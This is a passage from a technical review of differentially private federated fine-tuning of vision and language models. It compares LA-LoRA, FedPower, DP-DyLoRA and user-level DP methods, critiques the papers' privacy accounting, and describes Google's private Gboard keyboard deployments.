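The methods' accuracies differed by at most three points without privacy, but by much more with it. LA-LoRA kept 88% of the non-private gain over chance on CIFAR-100 and 73% on Tiny-ImageNet, while DP-LoRA kept 67% and 37%. LA-LoRA still lost almost 10 points on CIFAR-100 and 22 on Tiny-ImageNet, the harder dataset.

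Both parts of the method helped. On CIFAR-100 at ε = 1, smoothing alone raised DP-LoRA's accuracy from 56.0% to 68.0%, alternation alone to 69.9%, and the two together to 74.6%.

It's less clear that they helped by reducing amplified noise. When Liu and colleagues tightened the privacy budget from ε = 3 to ε = 1, the noise multiplier for CIFAR-100 rose from 0.195 to 0.56, which makes the noise 2.9 times as large and the product of two noise terms about 8 times as large. DP-LoRA's accuracy fell by only half a point, much less than that increase should have caused.

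| Method, CIFAR-100 | Without privacy | ε = 3 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-LoRA | 83.2% | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| LA-LoRA | 84.2% | 75.3% | 74.9% | 74.6% |

Nearly all of the loss had already occurred at ε = 3. A higher rank lengthens the noise vector, but LA-LoRA's accuracy at ε = 1 still rose from 72.9% at rank 8 to 75.3% at rank 32.

Clipping is a plausible cause of low-rank adaptation's difficulty under differential privacy. Liu and colleagues set each layer's clipping bound to the median length of its gradients, which shortened about half of them regardless of how much noise was added. They did not report a run with clipping but no noise, which would show whether clipping is responsible.

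Privacy noise hurt DP-LoRA much more in federated training. The team also trained Swin-T, a smaller network with 28 million weights, on CIFAR-100 at ε = 3. With the same noise multiplier, DP-LoRA reached 76.1% accuracy on centralized data and 45.4% when the data were spread over the clients. Alternating the factors raised accuracy by 1.2 points in the central run and 11.2 in the federated one.

The unevenness of the data affected accuracy far more than the privacy budget did. At ε = 3, changing the split from moderately uneven (α = 0.6) to very uneven (α = 0.1) lowered LA-LoRA's accuracy from 89.6% to 75.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 80.8% to 62.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. Tightening ε from 3 to 1 on the very uneven split reduced accuracy by only 0.7 and 1.3 points, respectively. With only eight clients, a single institution can hold most of the examples of a class. Because only half the clients take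 part in each round, that class is then nearly absent from half of the training rounds.

### Results on language tasks

Differential privacy reduced accuracy much less on GLUE. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base, a language model with 125 million weights, on four GLUE tasks, using 20 clients with four taking part in each round. The data were divided fairly evenly among the clients (α = 0.8). These are the accuracies at a stated ε of 1.

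| Task | DP-LoRA | LA-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| QNLI: does a sentence answer a question? | 84.1% | 88.7% |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 79.9% | 82.4% |

The paper gives non-private scores only for a more uneven split (α = 0.3). The averages over the four tasks there were as follows.

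| Method | Without privacy | ε = 1 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-LoRA | 85.9% | 84.3% | 1.6 |
| FFA-LoRA | 86.8% | 85.1% | 1.7 |
| RoLoRA | 87.5% | 85.8% | 1.7 |
| LA-LoRA | 88.4% | 86.6% | 1.8 |

All four methods lost about the same amount when privacy was added. LA-LoRA led DP-LoRA by 2.4 points with privacy and 2.5 without it, so on these tasks it seems to be a better way to train LoRA in a federation, but not especially resistant to noise. It also did best on Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, averaging 89.4% at ε = 1 compared with 88.1% for DP-LoRA.

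Tran and colleagues tested FedPower on the same four tasks with RoBERTa-large and six clients, giving each client an equal random share of the data. Their averages count MNLI twice because it has two test sets, one from the same sources as the training data and one from different sources. In these tests, FedLoRA is ordinary LoRA, except that the server adds noise.

| Method | Without privacy | ε = 9 | ε = 6 | ε = 3 |
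|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedLoRA | 88.0% | 86.3% | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| FFA-LoRA | 88.8% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.0% |
| FedPower | 89.5% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 85.2% |

FedPower had the highest average at every privacy budget, but FFA-LoRA lost the least between no privacy and ε = 3. FFA-LoRA dropped 3.8 points and FedPower dropped 4.3, so FedPower's lead over FFA-LoRA shrank to 0.2 points. An institution that needs a strict privacy budget would gain little from using FedPower, which is more complicated.

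The scores for individual tasks appear under the wrong headings in the paper. It lists FedPower's non-private accuracy as 95.3% on the first MNLI test set and 86.2% on SST-2, although SST-2 is the easier task. One failed run scored 50.92% in the first column, which matches 444 correct answers out of 872, the size of SST-2's test set. It also scored below 50% in the last two columns, which is plausible for MNLI, with its three classes, but odd for the two-class tasks named there. The correct order is probably SST-2, QNLI, QQP and then the two MNLI sets. If so, FedPower's accuracy at ε = 3 was 93.0% on SST-2, 85.0% on QNLI, 83.3% on QQP and about 82% on MNLI.

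This correction doesn't change the averages, but it undermines one of the paper's explanations. At ε = 3, FFA-LoRA beat FedPower by two points in the second column. Tran and colleagues attribute this to better generalization to unfamiliar sources, but the column is probably QNLI, which doesn't test such generalization.

### Do the privacy guarantees hold?

Both sets of experiments protect single examples, not all of a person's data. FedPower's guarantee doesn't protect against the server, while LA-LoRA's clients have some protection from it because they add noise before sending anything.

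That protection is weaker than the headline figure. An outsider sees only the average of several clients' factors, in which every client's noise helps to hide the others. The server sees each client's factors separately and knows who took part. With N clients, of which a fraction q join each round, Liu and colleagues give the server's ε as

ε_server = ε · √(N/q).

In the image experiments, N is 8 and q is 0.5, so an ε of 1 toward outsiders becomes 4 toward the server. In the language experiments, N is 20 and q is 0.2, so the same ε becomes 10, which is hardly a guarantee. A nominal ε of 3 becomes 12 toward the server in the image experiments and 30 in the language experiments.

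Even the guarantee toward outsiders looks wrong for the larger language datasets. For MNLI, Liu and colleagues used noise multipliers of 0.195 at ε = 1 and 0.067 at ε = 3. These are almost inversely proportional to ε, a relationship that holds only when the multiplier is well above 1. At 0.067, one example can shift a client's noisy sum by 15 standard deviations of the noise, or about 7.5 after averaging over four clients, which is still easy to detect.

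If the clients hold equal amounts of data, each MNLI example has about a 28% chance of being in at least one batch during training. Under the standard assumption that an observer sees every step, the true ε is then 5 or more where the paper states 1, and above 20 where it states 3. The 82.4% accuracy on MNLI is therefore not evidence of good accuracy at a strict privacy budget. QQP has the same problem, with noise multipliers nearly as small.

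The multipliers for SST-2 and for CIFAR-100 at ε = 1 pass the same check only if a single clipping bound covers the whole gradient, but Liu and colleagues clip each layer separately. One image can affect every layer at once, so hiding its influence takes more noise. They don't describe adjusting for this, or accounting for the privacy lost by computing the median gradient lengths from private data.

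FedPower's accounting has a different gap. Its theorem for single examples sets the noise in proportion to q_c · q_s, where q_c is the chance that a client joins a round and q_s is the chance that an example enters a batch. This discount is correct if the client takes one local step. If it takes L steps with a new batch each time, the chance that the example influences the update rises to

1 − (1 − q_s)^L.

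On SST-2, each client has about 11,200 sentences and uses batches of 128, so q_s, the chance that a given sentence is used in one step, is 1.1%. Over ten local steps, the chance that it is used at least once rises to 11%, and the theorem's formula would then require nearly ten times as much noise. Tran and colleagues do not state how many local steps they used, so readers can't calculate the correct ε from the paper.

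Their proof also bounds the wrong quantity. The noise has to cover how far the factors can move when one example changes, but the proof only shows that the factors can't be longer than the clipping bound. Two vectors of length 1 can be 2 apart if they point in opposite directions, and here the directions depend on the data. Allowing for this in both factors raises the bound by a factor of up to 2√2 (about 2.8). A larger noise multiplier would repair the guarantee, but the accuracy with that much noise is unknown.

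### A million users instead of eight institutions

LoRA has done much better in simulations of large phone networks. *DP-DyLoRA* (Xu, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned transformers with 22 to 29 million weights for text, image and speech tasks. Its privacy guarantee covers all of a user's data at ε = 2. The noise was set for an assumed million users, with 10,000 in each round, but the simulations trained at most 100 clients per round.

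Training fewer weights was often essential. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labeled as positive or negative, full fine-tuning learned almost nothing at ε = 2, even with an assumed 50 million users. LoRA reached 70.4% accuracy with one million users, compared with 73.6% without privacy. The exception was CIFAR-10, where full fine-tuning with a million users nearly matched its non-private accuracy. LoRA also did better on average than three other ways of training a small part of the network, including one that trains only the bias terms.

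Ordinary LoRA still lost about seven points on average over five classification tasks. DP-DyLoRA reduces this loss by varying the rank. In each round, the server draws a rank between 1 and 16, and the whole cohort trains only that many columns of B and rows of A. If clients drew their own ranks, their updates would have different lengths, which would break the privacy guarantee. Clients could pad the shorter updates with zeros, but the highest ranks would then get little signal and the full amount of noise.

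| Method | Average accuracy without privacy | Average accuracy at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 85.5% | 77.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 88.1% | 82.3% |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 88.2% | 81.0% |
| DyLoRA | 87.2% | 86.4% |

DP-DyLoRA scored less than a point below the same method without privacy and about two points below the best non-private result. On average it trains about half as many weights per round as rank-16 LoRA, but that can't fully explain the small drop, because rank-8 LoRA trains a similar number and scored four points lower. DP-DyLoRA updates the first column of B and the first row of A in every round but the last column and row in only about one round in 16, so it may concentrate what it learns in the parts it trains most often. The server also evaluates all 16 ranks, and choosing the best one would give DP-DyLoRA an advantage over fixed-rank LoRA.

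About half of DP-DyLoRA's improvement over rank-16 LoRA came from one task, identifying the artist of a painting, where accuracy rose from 61.7% to 75.5%. Speech recognition was harder for both methods. With privacy, the word error rate was 69.3% for rank-16 LoRA and 58.0% for DP-DyLoRA, compared with 51.7% for LoRA without privacy.

DP-DyLoRA does not specifically address the product of noises or the averaging mismatch. It still adds noise to both factors, and the server still averages them separately. A large population by itself reduces the product of noises, because spreading the noise over 10,000 clients makes the noise in each factor small and the product of the two even smaller.

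Uneven data also did less harm in Xu and colleagues' experiments than in LA-LoRA's. They used full fine-tuning on artificial splits of four datasets. A Dirichlet α of 0.1 gave almost the same results as an even split, except for a drop of about three points on the paintings. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 14 points, but only at α = 0.01, where most clients have a single class. In most of these simulations, each round drew 100 of 1,000 clients, who together usually covered all the classes even when no single client did.

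## How close do language models come to non-private quality?

By 2021, privately fine-tuned language models could score within a few points of non-private ones, but the privacy budgets were loose and the guarantee protected only individual examples. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) froze the pretrained weights and used DP-SGD to train a small set of added weights, such as LoRA matrices, on centralized data. For RoBERTa-Large, they compared the result with non-private fine-tuning of all the weights.

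| Task | Without privacy | ε = 6.7 |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| QNLI | 94.7% | 90.8% |
| QQP | 92.2% | 87.4% |
| MNLI | 90.2% | 87.8% |
| Average | 93.4% | 90.3% |

The private version trained 0.94% as many weights. The best earlier private method had averaged 83.9% on these tasks, with a weaker privacy guarantee (ε = 8).

Writing text was harder than classifying it. Yu and colleagues measured BLEU on DART, a task in which a model turns structured data into sentences. BLEU scores how closely the wording matches human-written references, on a scale from 0 to 100.

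| Model | Without privacy | ε = 6.8 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Medium | 47.1 | 42.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2-Large | 47.5 | 43.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2-XL | 48.1 | 43.8 | 4.3 |

Larger models lost less accuracy with private training, including on MNLI, where RoBERTa-Base lost 4.1 points and RoBERTa-Large lost 2.4. RoBERTa-Base kept 92% of its non-private gain over chance, and RoBERTa-Large kept 96%. Yu and colleagues found this surprising because more weights usually mean more noise, and smaller models had often done best in earlier private training.

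Yu and colleagues' explanation is that noise in a few added weights can disturb the network in only a few directions, which leaves most of what it learned in pretraining intact. Earlier non-private work had also found that larger pretrained models need fewer trainable weights to learn a new task, but they did not test whether this holds under differential privacy. The trend may also level off, since GPT-2-XL lost only 0.1 points less than GPT-2-Large.

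The guarantee of ε = 6.7 was weak by the standards of the FLAIR experiments, since the factor e^ε is about 810. The paper defines neighboring datasets by one user's data, but its algorithm clips each example separately, so the guarantee holds only at the sample level. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that sample-level DP does little to stop attacks that infer whether a person's text was in the training data.

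Researchers have since tested larger models and user-level guarantees, but privacy still reduces quality. *DP-SelFT* (2026), a method for centrally fine-tuning selected parts of a language model, is designed to limit the damage from clipping and noise.

### TinyLlama with a million assumed users

In 2024, Granqvist and colleagues tested a much stricter guarantee, with ε = 2 for everything a user contributed. They fine-tuned TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-weight language model, for 1,000 rounds using rank-8 LoRA. They used the same noise cohort and assumed population of one million users as in their FLAIR run.

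The experiments used three datasets. Stanford Alpaca has 52,002 instructions with answers, Aya has 204,112 prompts and answers in many languages from human annotators, and OpenAssistant supplied 85,318 pairs of user messages and replies. The same benchmark suite includes a much smaller model, a transformer with two million weights trained from scratch to predict the next word in Stack Overflow posts. The perplexities are listed below.

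| Model and dataset | Without privacy | Independent noise | Banded noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama, Alpaca | 3.61 | 3.62 | 3.62 |
| TinyLlama, Aya | 4.02 | 4.19 | 4.20 |
| TinyLlama, OpenAssistant | 6.39 | 6.52 | 6.53 |
| Small transformer, Stack Overflow | about 61 | 69.1 | 62.5 |

Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so ratios are easier to compare across datasets than differences. Private training with independent noise raised perplexity by 0.3% on Alpaca, 4.2% on Aya and 2.0% on OpenAssistant. For the small Stack Overflow model, the increase was about 13%.

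Alpaca gives the best result but is the least realistic of the three datasets. It has no real users, so Granqvist and colleagues randomly assigned its examples to roughly 3,250 artificial users, about 16 each, which makes the users' data all look alike. Aya and OpenAssistant record who contributed each text, and privacy reduced quality more on both.

Even on Aya, a "user" can be just part of one person's data. The team split data from annotators with more than 64 pairs into several users with at most 64 pairs each. Someone with 640 pairs would count as ten users, so ε = 2 per user could add up to ε = 20 for that person.

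The results tables don't include the untuned model, so we don't know how much of the non-private gain private training keeps. We can make a rough estimate from the results for SCAFFOLD, which did worse than federated averaging on all three datasets. Its worst perplexities, with or without privacy, were 3.79 on Alpaca, 4.77 on Aya and 7.00 on OpenAssistant. If the untuned model's perplexities were at least that high, private federated averaging kept at least 94%, 77% and 79% of the non-private gain. That assumption is plausible, but badly tuned training can make a model worse than it was at the start. If that happened with SCAFFOLD, the real shares would be lower.

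Granqvist and colleagues scored these models only on perplexity. A model can predict reference answers almost as well as another and still follow instructions less reliably, so their results don't show how good the private model's own answers are.

### Why didn't banded noise help TinyLlama?

Banded noise removed about four fifths of the increase in perplexity caused by privacy on Stack Overflow but none of it on TinyLlama, even though it is designed to reduce the noise that builds up over training.

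The difference probably comes from how much the noise harms each model, since both receive similar amounts. At rank 8, LoRA trains about 1.1 million of TinyLlama's weights if it adapts only the query and value matrices, a common choice, compared with two million in the Stack Overflow model. With independent noise, the formulas for the noise multiplier and the noise length give a noise vector of length about 0.14C per round for TinyLlama and 0.22C for the Stack Overflow model, where C is the clipping bound.

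A pretrained model already predicts text well and needs only a small correction. The Stack Overflow model learns everything from noisy updates and trains for twice as many rounds, so noise that cancels can help it more. The FLAIR results are consistent with this, since banded noise barely changed the accuracy of the pretrained ResNet-18.

Banded noise does not always help much when a network is trained from scratch, though. On CIFAR-10 with evenly mixed data, accuracy was 70.4% without privacy, 68.8% with independent noise and 69.2% with banded noise, so banded noise recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost with independent noise.

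On Alpaca, private training barely reduced quality, so a better noise mechanism had little to recover. On Aya, perplexity rose by about 0.17 with either kind of noise. Clipping is a likely cause, because both mechanisms clip the updates in the same way, and clipping distorts the average more when users differ. Aya's annotators write in different languages, whereas Alpaca's artificial users hardly differ. A run with clipping but no noise would test this explanation. If perplexity still rose to about 4.19, a better noise mechanism could not help, but a different clipping bound might.

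### Sampling examples or sampling users

A company that already holds its users' text in a datacenter can also train with user-level DP. Charles et al. (2024) and Chua et al. (2024) compared the two main ways to do this.

In example sampling, the developer keeps at most G examples from each user and pools them. Each training step draws examples from the pool at random, regardless of who wrote them. The algorithm clips each example's gradient, as in ordinary DP-SGD, but adds enough noise to hide the contribution of a user with G examples.

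In user sampling, each step draws users instead of examples. The algorithm averages the gradients of up to G examples from each user, clips each average, sums the clipped averages and adds noise to the sum. This is close to a round of federated training, except that each user contributes one gradient rather than the result of several local steps.

Example sampling used to seem impractical because the standard conversion from sample-level to user-level DP gives very loose bounds. Charles and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation. Suppose a user has ten examples in the pool, and each has a 1% chance of entering a batch. In about 90% of steps none of them enters, in 9% one does, and in 0.4% two or more do. The new calculation uses this distribution, which the standard conversion ignores. In the team's tests, ε grew almost in proportion to G with the new calculation, whereas with the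 standard conversion it grew exponentially and sometimes had no finite bound.

Whether user sampling or example sampling needs less noise depends on how much a user's examples differ. If 16 gradients of length 1 from one person all point the same way, their average also has length 1. If they are all at right angles, the average has length ¼, so user sampling can use a clipping bound a quarter as large and add a quarter of the noise. Example sampling can't reduce its noise this way because it clips each gradient before combining them.

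Charles and colleagues tested both methods on a language model with 350 million weights, giving each the same number of gradient computations per step. The datasets were Stack Overflow, with 135.8 million examples from 342,477 users, and CC-News, a collection of web articles in which they treated each of 8,759 web domains as a user. To keep the private text out of pretraining, they removed near-copies of the fine-tuning data from the web text used to pretrain the model.

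User sampling did at least as well as example sampling in every setting on Stack Overflow. Its lead was largest at small ε and with a lot of computation. On CC-News it won in many settings but not all. Both methods beat the untuned model on both datasets at every privacy budget tested, including ε = 1, so the private data were useful even under a strict guarantee. (For CC-News, the accounting assumed ten times as many users as the dataset has.)

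Accounts of the CC-News result differ on which sampling method works better under strict privacy budgets. The 2024 paper lists small ε among the conditions where user sampling does especially well. But in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, a summary for Google Research, Ganesh and Charles (2025) say that example sampling did better on CC-News when they wanted more privacy or used little computation. In both accounts, user sampling benefits more from extra computation. Charles and colleagues also found that example sampling benefits more from extra users.

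Chua and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune GPT-2 small (125 million weights) on emails from about 18,000 Enron senders. They used the tighter accounting for example sampling. These are the best perplexities they found for each method.

| ε | Sampling examples | Sampling users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 |

Without privacy, the two methods reached perplexities of about 19.5 and 18.6 with ten records per sender. The choice of method changed perplexity by at most 0.2 points, while privacy at ε = 1 raised it by about 14. With user sampling, privacy at ε = 1 raised perplexity by 79%, compared with an increase of about 4% for TinyLlama on Aya. The main reason is probably that TinyLlama's noise level was calculated for 55 times as many users, though the models and texts also differ.

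The choice of training text had a modest effect on quality. User sampling worked best when taking random chunks of a sender's joined emails, while example sampling on the emails worked best when keeping each sender's longest ones. Under strict privacy budgets, example sampling also did better with fewer emails per sender, because the noise has to hide everything a sender contributes.

A more sophisticated method from the theoretical literature adds less noise when different users' gradients are nearly the same. Chua and colleagues calculated that it would help only if most gradients were within about a tenth of the clipping bound of each other. In their data, the distance between gradients was about as large as the bound.

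On the book summaries, privacy seemed to reduce quality less. With user sampling, perplexity was 27.3 at ε = 1 and 24.1 without privacy, even though the training set covers only about 184 books. Randomly selected training summaries had an average perplexity of 34.4, apparently measured before fine-tuning. Taken at face value, these figures mean that private training kept about 69% of the gain from non-private training. The real share is probably lower, because the 34.4 averages the perplexities of separate texts, which gives a higher figure than the usual calculation over all tokens together.

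Chua and colleagues also tried larger versions of GPT-2 on the summaries. The results below are for user sampling with ten records per book.

| Model | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 27.38 | 27.01 |
| GPT-2 medium | 21.77 | 21.44 |
| GPT-2 large | 19.19 | 18.93 |

GPT-2 large at ε = 1 predicted the summaries better than GPT-2 small did without privacy. Larger models have lower perplexity even before fine-tuning, so this doesn't mean GPT-2 large learned more from the summaries. Tightening ε from 8 to 1 raised perplexity by about 1.4% to 1.5% for all three sizes, so these results don't repeat the pattern in which larger models lost less quality.

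The ε values from both teams are best used to compare methods. The teams calculated ε as if each training step drew a fresh random sample, but their code shuffled the data and went through it in order, which can give weaker privacy. Charles and colleagues warn against using this shortcut to report guarantees for sensitive data.

### What a federated server can't do

Ganesh and Charles explain that a server training on people's phones can request computations from users but, unlike a datacenter, can't select individual examples from the whole population or choose which users are available. The first limit rules out example sampling, but user sampling usually works better. The second limit is more serious because the server loses the privacy gain from random sampling.

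Bandwidth also limits how many phones the server can contact, so federated experiments tend to use many examples from each of relatively few users. Earlier experiments on Stack Overflow data used 256 examples from each of 1,000 users per round. Charles and colleagues got a lower loss in a datacenter with 64 examples from each of 4,096 users, for about the same number of gradients. In their tests at ε = 4, it was better to reach 512 users per step before taking a second example from any of them.

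In a datacenter, developers can also inspect the data before training. Charles and colleagues found that, when sampling individual examples, the best limit on examples per user was close to the number held by the median user. For user sampling, they measured how much the average gradient shrank as they included more of a user's examples, then compared this with the benefit of adding more users. In federated training, each phone would have to compute its own share of these statistics.

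### Federated models above one billion weights

Few federated experiments from 2025 and 2026 combine a model this large with user-level DP and a test of the text it generates. Most protect less than a user's full data. The guarantee for Liu and colleagues' Llama-2-7B result at ε = 1 covers single examples, as does the one in *Beyond Parameter Aggregation* (2026), where clients share their models' answers to public prompts instead of the models' weights. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) protects single prompts.

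*DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) went beyond perplexity and scored federated models on MMLU, BBH and CRASS, which test knowledge and reasoning. However, its privacy guarantee was for datasets that differ in one sample, and ε was 25, which makes the factor e^ε about 72 billion. Even that ε is unreliable, because the paper set the noise with a textbook formula whose proof requires ε to be below 1.

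*FedMentor* (2025) fine-tuned language models on mental-health dialogue and reports results close to those of non-private training. Its three clients were each a social-media dataset, and it evaluated the answers with automatic metrics, without review by clinicians. The paper does not add up the privacy loss over the training rounds, so it gives no total ε to compare with answer quality.

In *DP-LAC*, the clearest test of user-level DP at this size, Mehmood, Xu and colleagues at Samsung (2026) fine-tuned TinyLlama on GLUE tasks with only 1,000 clients. They used rank-8 LoRA for 200 rounds. Their aim was to improve on a fixed clipping bound. Updates tend to shrink as a model learns, so a bound that suits the first round leads to too much noise later.

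Whenever the loss on a public validation set falls, DP-LAC lowers the bound by the same percentage. This uses no private data, so it needs no extra privacy budget. To choose the first bound, each client tries several values on its own data and votes for one, and the server adds noise to the vote counts. The table gives accuracy on SST-2, where guessing scores about 50%.

| Method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
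|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bound of 8 | 55.8% | 63.9% | 84.6% |
| DP-LAC, starting at 8 | 70.5% | 84.4% | 89.1% |
| DP-LAC, starting bound chosen by vote | 67.7% | 78.1% | 86.4% |

Lowering the bound helped a lot, but on this task voting on the starting value did worse than using 8. On QNLI, which also has two classes, no method scored above 59.1% at ε = 2. On MNLI, where guessing scores about 33%, the best result at ε = 4 was 50.1%.

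Mehmood and colleagues also used the method to fine-tune Qwen3-4B, a model with about four billion weights, to summarize chat conversations. They again used 1,000 clients but split the conversations among them at random, which removes the differences between users that a real service would have to handle.

These GLUE scores differ greatly from Granqvist and colleagues' results, although both teams adapted TinyLlama with rank-8 LoRA at ε = 2. The number of users is the most likely reason. With 1,000 clients, 200 rounds and 1.1 million trained weights, the norm of the noise vector in each round would be at least 30 times the clipping bound, even with the best cohort size. Granqvist and colleagues assumed a million users, and their noise norm was about a seventh of the bound.

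## What has worked on real devices?

The best-documented deployment of private federated training is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. In 2022, Google announced a privacy guarantee of ε = 8.9 for its Spanish model in Spain, the first formal guarantee for a production neural network trained directly on user data. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports more than 30 such models in over 15 countries, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69. By May 2025, Google had replaced every federated keyboard model that lacked differential privacy.

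Apple has also trained models on its phones. In 2021, its engineers described a federated system that, according to Daly and colleagues, led to models for Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard.

### The keyboard models

The Gboard models that Xu and colleagues described in 2023 are single-layer recurrent networks with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, depending on vocabulary size. Some suggest the next word, and others rank candidates for the word the user is typing.

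These models have to be small because the phone must train them and then run the finished model fast enough to keep up with typing. At four bytes per weight, a model with 6.4 million weights takes up 26 megabytes, while TinyLlama would take up 4.4 gigabytes. LoRA would shrink the upload, but the phone would still have to store and run the whole model.

Google pretrained each network on C4, a public collection of web pages, then trained it on phones with DP-FTRL and a fixed clipping bound. Each round used at least 6,500 phones and a noise multiplier of 7. In tests on more than three language tasks, training with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7 gave about the same accuracy as training with 500 phones and a multiplier of 0.54, but with much more privacy.

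A phone had to wait between two and six days before taking part again. The table shows some of the next-word models. Accuracy is the share of predictions that match the word the person typed next, and the change is relative to the model Google was replacing.

| Model | Rounds | Most rounds per phone | ε | Change in live accuracy | Previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, Germany | 930 | 4 | about 6.4 | +12.49% | Word counts |
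| Portuguese, Portugal | 530 | 8 | 13.69 | +7.82% | Word counts |
| English, US | 2,800 | 7 | about 11 | +0.11% | Neural, no DP |
| English, US, with secure aggregation | 1,360 | 2 | 4.49 | +0.15% | Neural, no DP |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 3,600 | 3 | about 6.2 | +0.29% | Neural, no DP |
| English, India | 1,290 | 6 | about 10 | +0.40% | Neural, no DP |
| Spanish, Mexico | 1,980 | 5 | about 7.5 | +0.29% | Neural, no DP |

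(The approximate values come from interpolating between Google's published conversions from another privacy measure. All use δ = 10⁻¹⁰.)

The private models matched the non-private neural networks they replaced. People picked the suggestions slightly less often in the US (by 0.39%) and Mexico (by 0.15%), and slightly more often in Brazil and India. However, these tests compare successive products rather than the same training with and without noise, so other improvements in the training may have hidden some of the loss from privacy.

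### Accounting without random sampling

Most simulations assume that the server draws each cohort at random and in secret. Google's older system was far from this. During the 38 days it spent training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular times of day, had a better chance of taking part.

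Google therefore claims no privacy gain from sampling. Its accounting uses the largest number of rounds that any phone could have joined and the smallest gap between two of those rounds. Both depend on how many phones are eligible. Portugal has an estimated 830,000 eligible phones, so with 6,500 per round, a phone could sit out at most about 128 rounds before it had to be used again. The actual minimum gap was 54 rounds. In Brazil, with about 16.6 million phones, the minimum gap was 909 rounds.

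Timers control these gaps imprecisely, because Google sets them in hours but the gaps are counted in rounds for the privacy accounting. The US model with a two-day timer had a minimum gap of 371 rounds, although the population was large enough for about 2,000. The version with secure aggregation had a six-day timer and a minimum gap of 622 rounds. It also trained for half as many rounds, which helped reduce ε from about 11 to 4.49.

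Because of the gain from sampling, a simulated ε can be much lower than phones could achieve with the same noise. For example, the 2024 FLAIR simulation at ε = 2 would have an ε of roughly 35 with the same independent noise if each user participated 25 times without secret sampling. Correlated noise narrows this gap, which is why Google uses it.

### What did public pretraining contribute?

Pretraining on C4 cut the private training needed to reach a given accuracy by about 1,000 rounds. The British English model, for example, trained for 980 rounds, and each phone could take part in at most four. Another 1,000 rounds would have roughly doubled that limit and probably raised ε from about 6 to 9 or more.

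Pretrained models sometimes lost accuracy in the first few rounds of training on phones, and beyond a certain point more pretraining didn't improve the final model, so the team used only half of C4. Pretraining doesn't explain all the progress on privacy. The 2023 Spanish model in Spain had a lower ε than its predecessor, which had no pretraining, mainly because a longer timer spread out each phone's participation.

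Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, measured the model's performance before it was trained on user data. They also tried to make the pretraining text more like what people type on their phones, using a large language model to select C4 passages that people might discuss there, rewrite some of them as chats, and generate other chats from scratch. The results for US users follow.

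| Pretraining text | Accuracy before private training | Private rounds to reach 17% |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 11.8% | about 1,100 |
| Selected C4 and synthetic chats | 14.5% | about 600 |

Training on phones therefore improved the model pretrained on C4 by at least five points. Pretraining on better text achieved about half of that improvement before private training began, and nearly halved the number of private training rounds needed. Much of this advantage disappeared as private training continued. In live tests of the final models at the same privacy budget, US users corrected 0.64% fewer words and typed 0.11% faster with the model pretrained on synthetic data.

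Private data can also guide the choice of pretraining text. In *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning*, Yu, Gopi and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier with differential privacy to recognize web text that resembled the Enron emails, then pretrained on the best matches. After private fine-tuning, a model with 82 million weights did as well as a 124-million-weight model with ordinary pretraining. They trained centrally, with a total privacy budget of ε = 7.3 that applied to single passages of text. Their method has since been used in a commercial text-prediction model.

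### How strict are the deployed budgets?

Comparing Google's values of ε directly with those in research papers makes Google's guarantees look weaker than they are, because Google uses a stricter δ (10⁻¹⁰) than many simulations do (about 10⁻⁶). The last column converts some of Google's guarantees to the looser δ.

| Keyboard model | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal (2023) | 13.69 | about 10.5 |
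| English, US, with secure aggregation (2023) | 4.49 | about 3.3 |
| Spanish, Mexico (newer) | 11.58 | about 8.9 |
| Indonesian (newer) | 2.74 | about 2.0 |
| Portuguese, Brazil (newer) | 1.23 | about 0.9 |

The newer models in the table use BLT noise. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* lists eight launches with this mechanism, and three of them have an ε of 3 or less after conversion. The other five have weaker privacy guarantees than the ε of 1 to 3 common in papers. The Indonesian model performed about as well as the one it replaced, which had no differential privacy.

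Google got below ε = 1 in Brazil by using more than 12,000 phones per round and letting each phone take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds. A smaller country has too few phones for this. Nearly doubling the cohort in Brazil meant that a phone might take part twice instead of once, but Google could add enough extra noise with the larger cohort that ε still fell from 1.25 to 0.98.

Better noise mechanisms also helped. For the Spanish model in Spain, switching from tree-based noise to matrix factorization lowered ε from 5.37 to 3.42 without using more phones per round. BLT did better than both older mechanisms when training on phones. Each cell below gives ε and next-word accuracy on phones held out from training.

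| Model | Older noise | BLT |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Spain | 4.82, 14.1% (banded) | 3.46, 14.0% |
| Indonesian | 9.29, 5.8% (tree) | 3.93, 5.9% |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 1.32, 13.8% (banded) | 1.25, 13.9% |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 11.27, 13.6% (tree) | 10.19, 13.8% |

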